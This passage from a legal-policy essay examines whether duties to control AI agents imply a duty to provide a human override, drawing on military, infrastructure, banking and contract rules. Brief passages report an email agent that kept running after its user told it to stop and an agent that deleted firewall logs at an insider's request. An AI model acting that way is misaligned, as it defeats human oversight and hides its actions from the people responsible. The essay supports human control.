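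The 2023 directive still appears to be in force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* treats the directive's human-judgment requirement as established policy. It reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill, finished in June 2026, would write the phrase into law. The draft would also require systems to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. This requirement wouldn't guarantee an override either, because a commander can be responsible for a drone she can't recall.

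Pressure to field such weapons is growing. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports plans to have a new command operating by October 2027, but no change to the directive.

Many military AI agents fall outside the directive because it excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber operations and systems that aren't weapons. M-25-21 covers AI used in the department's ordinary administration, such as an agent that decides on employees' pay, but not AI used as a component of a national security system. An agent that breaks into enemy computers could therefore fall outside both documents. The department's ethical principle on deactivation would still apply, because it covers the department's AI in general.

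### Power, water and other infrastructure

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance from CISA, the American agency for cyber and infrastructure security. Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, such as the pumps in a water plant.

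The guidance advises infrastructure companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. For example, a water plant might use AI to work out how much chlorine to add. If the AI only recommends a dose, an engineer can check it against a separate sensor before changing anything, whereas letting the AI set the dose itself may make the water unsafe before anyone notices. The agencies also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

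Any process that uses AI should have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators need to be able to take over the process as well as stop the AI, because a town still needs water after its plant has switched the AI off. They should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance can get before they take over, and add the steps for bypassing it to their emergency procedures. Staff also need to keep their manual skills.

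The agencies prefer designs that need less intervention. For example, a plant can send its sensor readings to an AI agent without giving the agent a permanent connection back into the control network, so that the agent could give bad advice but couldn't open a valve.

Six agencies published broader guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026, titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends that designers provide for monitoring and interruption during a task, human approval of decisions, and the ability to reverse actions afterwards. An uncertain agent should stop by default and refer the problem to a person.

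The designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and never leave that choice to the agent. In one of the guidance's examples, a company gives an agent broad access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. An agent that judged risk for itself might treat deleting the logs as routine tidying. Under the guidance, the company would hold any request to delete logs until a person had reviewed it.

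Of the two cyber agency texts, this one describes an override more fully, but it is general advice, and the agencies disclaim liability for losses from relying on it. In August, after an incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice and recommended that individuals, too, keep a person in the loop to review, approve and monitor agents.

CISA and its partners also tell infrastructure companies to take existing regulations into account when they add AI. Some AI systems may not meet the safety standards these sites require, and their decisions can be hard to trace, which complicates regulatory audits. If a binding safety standard rules out an AI system, adding a manual fallback won't make using the system lawful.

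### Passing the duty on to suppliers

M-25-21 binds the agency that uses the AI, not the supplier, even when the supplier develops or runs the AI on the agency's behalf. If the housing agency rents its agent and the supplier hasn't provided a way to intervene, the housing agency is out of compliance.

The agency can solve this in the contract, but the memorandum's procurement recommendations don't mention a stop or any other override. They cover data rights, protection against dependence on one supplier, and performance monitoring. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, instructs agencies on how to buy AI responsibly, according to the National Law Review.

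The timing of a risk assessment can matter as much as the wording of the rules. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and suppliers struggle to combine the AI guidance with ordinary procurement rules, especially when deciding at what stage to assess risks. Suppose a housing agency buys an agent that sends termination letters. If it assesses the risks after signing the contract, it may discover that only the supplier can halt the agent, and then it has to pay for a change, seek a waiver or give up the product. Before signing, it could have asked for a demonstration with 100 test cases, pressed stop halfway through, and counted how many letters still went out.

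The weapons directive instead gives the duties to the department's own organisations, which design and buy the weapons, and sets no standard contract terms. But a manufacturer can't sell the armed forces a new autonomous weapon that fails the senior review, so it has a strong reason to build what the reviewers want. Most agencies that buy office software have no comparable check before they use it.

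The guidance for operational technology is the most specific about contracts. It tells infrastructure companies to specify when they can disable a product's AI features and to keep control of that decision. It also tells them to ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the supplier. A water plant with these terms could switch off a pump's built-in AI without waiting for the manufacturer, and could hold the manufacturer to the contract if the switch didn't work.

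The guidance on agents addresses suppliers directly. Its advice on interruption is mainly for developers, and its advice on approving high-impact actions is mainly for vendors and the organisations that operate agents. None of them is legally required to follow the guidance, but a buyer can copy it into the contract.

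## Does a duty to control an agent include a duty to provide an override?

British senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of a bank effectively, and American brokers must supervise their trading. Neither rule mentions a way to stop an AI agent. Whether firms that use an agent still need a human override depends on whether they can comply with these rules without one.

### The case for an implied duty

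Suppose a bank employee is watching an agent pay suppliers. She sees it send £3,000 to the wrong company but cannot intervene until it has finished the batch. Few people would say that she supervises the agent.

Managers can supervise human clerks without a switch to turn them off because a clerk normally stops when told to. Summer Yue's email agent, however, kept going when she told it to stop. A bank that can't rely on its agent to obey that instruction needs another way to stop it.

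Another argument is that a duty implies the means needed to fulfil it. A rule that restaurants must keep raw meat cold needn't mention refrigerators, because a restaurant can't obey it without some way of cooling the meat. Perez applies similar reasoning to Korea's Framework Act on AI, which requires companies to respond to safety accidents and to assign people to oversee high-impact systems. Both tasks, he writes, "presuppose a capacity to stop" the system. Perez treats the lack of an explicit requirement for this capacity as a gap in the Act, but a Korean regulator could use the same observation to argue that the Act already requires it by implication.

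A duty to control an agent implies a duty to provide an override only where nothing else would give enough control. Similarly, a rule that restaurants must keep food cold doesn't require a refrigerator if ice would work as well.

In a 2015 notice on algorithmic trading, the regulator FINRA linked the duty to supervise to an override, but only as advice. The notice starts from brokers' "fundamental obligation" to supervise their trading, then suggests that they consider having a way to disable an algorithm, or the platform it runs on, quickly and in as few steps as possible. FINRA based its suggestions largely on problems its staff had found in examinations and investigations. It also says that supervision continues after an algorithm goes live, so a broker can't rely on having tested the code beforehand.

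The quick stop is one of about thirty suggestions in the notice, alongside keeping old versions of the code and starting with a small pilot. FINRA says a broker that adopted all of them might still not have met its obligations. The notice is good evidence that a regulator expects competent supervision to include a way of switching the algorithm off, but it doesn't establish that supervision without one is always unlawful.

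### Silence in the rules

European trading rules require a kill function, and European machinery law requires an emergency stop. German law requires that someone be able to deactivate a driverless car. A bank can therefore argue that lawmakers explicitly require a stop when they want one, and that they deliberately left it out of rules that require only "control".

A rule's silence on overrides proves less if the rule wasn't written with AI agents in mind. Britain's conduct rule for senior managers predates them, so its silence doesn't reflect a decision about whether agents need an override. The rule also doesn't mention passwords or staff rotas, yet a manager could hardly claim to control the business effectively without them.

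The objection is much stronger when the drafters knew about overrides and chose not to require them. Korea's AI Act refers to the emergency shutdown in an older law, but only to fund research into making it work. Lawmakers who were still funding that research probably didn't think their oversight clause already required a shutdown function. This weakens the argument built on Perez's remark. Similarly, the Financial Stability Board's June draft lists a kill switch as one of six forms of oversight and lets the firm choose, so a supervisor would struggle to argue that the draft requires a kill switch.

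Rejected bills are weaker evidence of what a duty to control an agent requires. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a shutdown requirement for developers of the largest AI models, but that veto does not affect what "control" means in a British banking rule.

### Controls that work without a person

Spending caps, narrow permissions and automatic stops weaken the argument more, because they are sometimes enough. Perez partly agrees. Research suggests that nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, so he wants regulation to move "upstream and outward", towards permissions and gates that limit what the agent can do before anyone needs to stop it.

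A bank can check whether its limits are enough by working out the worst the agent could do before a person next looks:

*worst case = most the agent may pay in a day × days until the next check*

Suppose a bank lets an agent pay at most £2,000 a day, and only to suppliers already on the bank's list. An accountant reviews the payments every weekday morning. Over a weekend, the agent could make at most three days of bad payments, or £6,000, and the bank could probably recover much of that from suppliers it knows. The bank can reasonably say that it controls this agent without an override. If the cap were £2 million a day, £6 million would be at risk, and that claim would be hard to defend.

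The calculation covers only harm that the limit measures. A cap on payments won't prevent the agent from sending suppliers false accusations of fraud.

Automatic controls also tend to need a person eventually. When an agent reaches its limit, someone has to decide whether to raise it, and an employee who can lower the limit to zero already has a way to stop the agent. Perez suggests that the law could require delayed finality, an interval before certain actions become irreversible, for example by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping a deleted file recoverable. The automatic delay helps only if somebody can cancel the action in time.

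The objection therefore holds for agents whose worst case is small and predictable, so not every agent needs an override.

### Stops that cause harm

Halting the supplier agent could stop payments to the company that refills the bank's cash machines. According to Perez, California's vetoed bill would have required a developer to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The danger of stopping an agent abruptly is a good reason to choose the form of override carefully. An orderly halt would let a payment agent finish the payment in progress, and an employee could then pay the urgent invoices by hand. With an automated drug pump, the nurse needs to be able to take over the dose, because cutting it off might kill the patient.

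Machinery law doesn't require an emergency stop on machines whose risk it wouldn't reduce, and agents also need an exception like this. For example, an agent that makes one large, irreversible transfer a month needs an approval gate instead of a stop. Since an approval gate is a form of override, the exception changes only the kind of override the bank needs.

### People who override badly

If people approve dangerous requests, ignore alarms and lose concentration, requiring an override may achieve very little. Htin argues that a regulator who requires a task people can't reliably perform is "effectively mandating a breach of duty".

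Stopping an agent is often easier than verifying its work. An employee who learns that payments to new suppliers have tripled since lunch can halt the agent without knowing which payments are wrong, but she has to learn of the increase in time to act. The Philippine broadcaster GMA Network reported that the Financial Stability Board's draft warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff being aware or able to intervene quickly.

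Perez's incident data are slightly encouraging. Someone or something stopped the system in 32% of incidents involving agentic systems, compared with 18% of those involving non-agentic tools. Still, about two-thirds of the agentic systems were not stopped. The data include only 120 agentic incidents, most of them involving physical harm, and Perez calls the autonomy classification the least reliable of his descriptive labels. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how an accounts clerk would respond to a faulty payment agent.

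Htin proposes improving human oversight by requiring deployers to design it around what people can do and developers to supply systems that people can oversee. He argues that a developer can build in the necessary features for much less than all its customers together would spend compensating for their absence.

The objection can also weaken the case of a bank that raises it. If its staff can't be trusted to stop the agent in time, the bank has a good reason to add better alarms or give the agent less money to spend, but no reason to remove the staff's ability to stop it while leaving the agent's powers unchanged.

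### Rented agents

A bank that rents its agent can't switch off the model or the supplier's servers. Perez thinks such deployers depend on their suppliers more than airlines depend on aircraft makers. An airline has its own engineers and flight data, but a bank can't inspect the model inside its agent.

But the bank's duty to control its payments doesn't require it to stop the model for everyone else. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer of a high-risk system suspends only its own use and doesn't decide whether the system keeps running for the provider's other customers. If the agent pays from the bank's account with a credential that the bank issued, the bank can cancel the credential.

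The objection is stronger when the supplier holds the credentials. Suppose the agent orders office equipment through the supplier's own accounts with dozens of sellers. The bank can't revoke those logins, so it needs the supplier to act. If the supplier won't promise to, the bank should find another product or have staff place the orders.

### Having an override and having to use it

Perez separates the duty to be able to stop an agent from the duty to stop it. He proposes that whoever controls a place where an agent can be halted should have to maintain the capacity to halt it there, and should have to use that capacity when ordered.

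A duty to control an agent doesn't always include a duty to provide an override. Korea's older informatisation law can require a company to use an emergency shutdown that it never had to install, and the EU AI Act splits the two duties between the provider and the deployer.

A supervisor can check that the bank is able to override an agent before anything goes wrong, by asking it to halt a test agent. Whether staff used the override properly is much harder to judge, because the question usually arises after something has gone wrong. Htin warns that courts may infer from an accident that someone failed to take a precaution. An employee who spent four minutes checking an ambiguous alert may have acted sensibly even if the bank lost a lot of money in that time. An implied duty should therefore strictly require an override but allow reasonable judgment about when to use it.

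Neither a duty to control an agent nor a duty to provide an override requires an employee to review every action. Review costs more as the number of refunds grows, whereas a stop costs about the same whether the agent pays ten refunds or ten thousand. Some laws reserve certain decisions for people, as Texas does for refusals of medical treatment, but a duty to control an activity doesn't normally require that.

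### The narrowest duty that survives

The objections leave a fairly narrow duty. A deployer must be able to halt an agent if a binding text requires the deployer to control or supervise the activity the agent carries out, the agent acts without prior approval, and it could do serious harm before its limits or the next human check took effect.

This excludes agents that only draft documents and those with tight, reliable limits. Whether an error counts as serious depends on the guidance's purpose. A few hundred wrongly rejected refunds may be serious under a British consumer rule but matter little to an American examiner looking for threats to the bank's finances.

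The duty falls on the deployer because the text binds the deployer. The deployer needs a way to halt the agent's actions wherever they reach other systems, usually at the credentials and tool connections. If the deployer runs the agent program itself, it should also be able to stop that program. The halt has to cover sub-agents and scheduled tasks, since a payment scheduled for the next morning is still part of the activity. The duty doesn't extend to the model's servers, the processors or the electricity supply.

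No general duty of control sets a number of seconds for the halt, but a bank can work out its own limit:

*time available = loss the bank can tolerate ÷ loss per minute*

If the bank can tolerate a loss of £50,000 and the agent is permitted to pay out £5,000 a minute, staff have ten minutes to notice a problem, decide what to do and halt the agent. If they take 25 minutes in an unannounced drill, the bank can either improve its alarms and procedures until they finish in ten, or cut the agent's limit to £2,000 a minute, which would keep the loss over 25 minutes to £50,000.

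Whoever runs the drill should count the payments that reach the bank's payment system after the order to stop, because the agent's screen may be wrong. At least one drill should take place at night or on a weekend if the agent operates then.

### What the contract must secure

Many companies run agents under contracts written for passive software, according to *Agentic AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Clifford Chance. These contracts often make the customer responsible for legal compliance, although the supplier largely controls how the agent behaves. Without explicit rights, the customer may be unable to suspend or override the agent in real time, see its logs or get the supplier's help with an investigation.

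The EU AI Act only partly addresses this. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the suppliers of its tools and components, but Perez notes that this provision does not cover stopping the system either.

A bank that rents its supplier-payment agent should therefore ask for at least these terms:

- The bank's own staff can halt the agent at any hour, without the supplier's consent.
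- The halt covers sub-agents, scheduled tasks and any credentials that the supplier holds for the agent.
- The supplier must complete its part within a stated time and confirm that the agent has stopped.
- The supplier preserves the logs and gives them to the bank, which may show them to its supervisor.
- The bank can test the halt before signing and at regular intervals, and gets notice before the supplier changes how it works.
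- The supplier obtains matching promises from any other company whose help the halt requires.

Perez proposes an interruption plan, agreed before the agent starts work, that would bind every party whose cooperation is needed to stop it. Getting every party to agree is likely to be the hardest part. A large bank might persuade its software supplier to sign such a plan, but a small clinic has little chance of getting an AI laboratory to do so.

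Compensation is a poor substitute for these rights. Clifford Chance reports that suppliers commonly disclaim responsibility for an agent's actions, such as wrongly authorising a supplier payment, and limit their liability to the fees the customer has paid. Suppose the bank has paid £60,000 in fees and the agent sends £900,000 to a fraudster who disappears. Even if the supplier pays up to the cap, the bank loses £840,000.

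Customers often can't negotiate the terms of off-the-shelf products. For these, Clifford Chance recommends restricting the agent's authority and having a person review important decisions. The bank can also insist on issuing the payment credential itself, so it can revoke the agent's access without anyone's help.

### Three agents compared

Under the five premises, the answer differs among an agent that trades shares at a French investment firm, one that pays suppliers for a British bank, and one that books appointments for an Irish clinic.

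| | Trading agent, France | Supplier-payment agent, Britain | Appointment agent, Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Yes, as algorithmic trading | Yes, as part of the bank's business | Only slightly; booking is not normally a medical function |
| Content | The firm must be able to withdraw orders immediately | Managers must take reasonable steps to control the business | At most, a person must reconsider certain decisions |
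| Necessity | The text already requires the override | Yes, if the agent can pay large sums without approval | Usually not, because staff can correct a booking |
| Force | Binding | Binding | Data protection law binds but rarely applies to a booking |
| Addressee | The firm, even if it rents the agent | The senior manager, who can have the bank revoke the credential | The clinic, which can close the agent's access to its calendar |
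| Result | Express duty | Arguable implied duty | Weak case |
| In another country | US: a strong implied duty, alongside automatic limits | EU: nearly express for network connections. US: weaker unless the bank's finances are at risk | US: also weak. Korea: a shutdown on request if lives are in imminent danger |

The French firm must provide a kill function even if its automatic limits work well, because the European trading rule requires both. An American broker could more easily argue that good automatic limits are enough, because its express duties concern limits that block bad orders in advance. The case for requiring an override rests instead on the broker's general duties to manage risk and supervise. FINRA's advice to have a quick way of disabling algorithms supports that case, as does the SEC's criticism of Knight Capital for lacking clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty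 system.

The British bank has a real dispute with its supervisor over Necessity. It might point out that staff approve every payment above £10,000 and review the rest each evening. Those checks are probably enough if the agent can make only five smaller payments a day. But if it can make 500, it could send almost £5 million before the evening review, and the supervisor has a much stronger argument. Both sides could cite the Financial Stability Board's final practices, which, in DIGIT's summary, call for human supervision proportionate to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each use.

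The supervisor would have a stronger case if the bank were in Ireland, because the EU's digital resilience law requires network connections that a bank can cut immediately. In the United States, an examiner would have to connect the missing override to a legal violation or a serious enough financial risk. A payment agent that could lose $5 million in a day might meet that test at a small bank but not at a very large one.

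It would still be sensible for the Irish clinic to have a stop, since its agent could cancel 400 appointments on a Sunday night. But a general duty to take care of patients is much less specific than a rule requiring control of the booking system. If a cancelled appointment harmed a patient, a court could ask whether a cheap stop would have prevented it. In the United States, the security rule under the health privacy law HIPAA deals with emergency operations but, according to Perez, doesn't require a clinic to be able to operate without AI. In Korea, if the agent put lives in imminent danger, a government agency could ask the clinic itself, as the user, to shut it down.

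The clinic's position would also change if the agent started deciding which patients were urgent. A patient with chest pain might get an appointment in three weeks, and a receptionist might correct the booking too late. The EU AI Act classes emergency patient triage as high-risk, so the provider of an agent intended for that purpose would have to build in a way to stop it once the Act's duties for such uses begin in December 2027.
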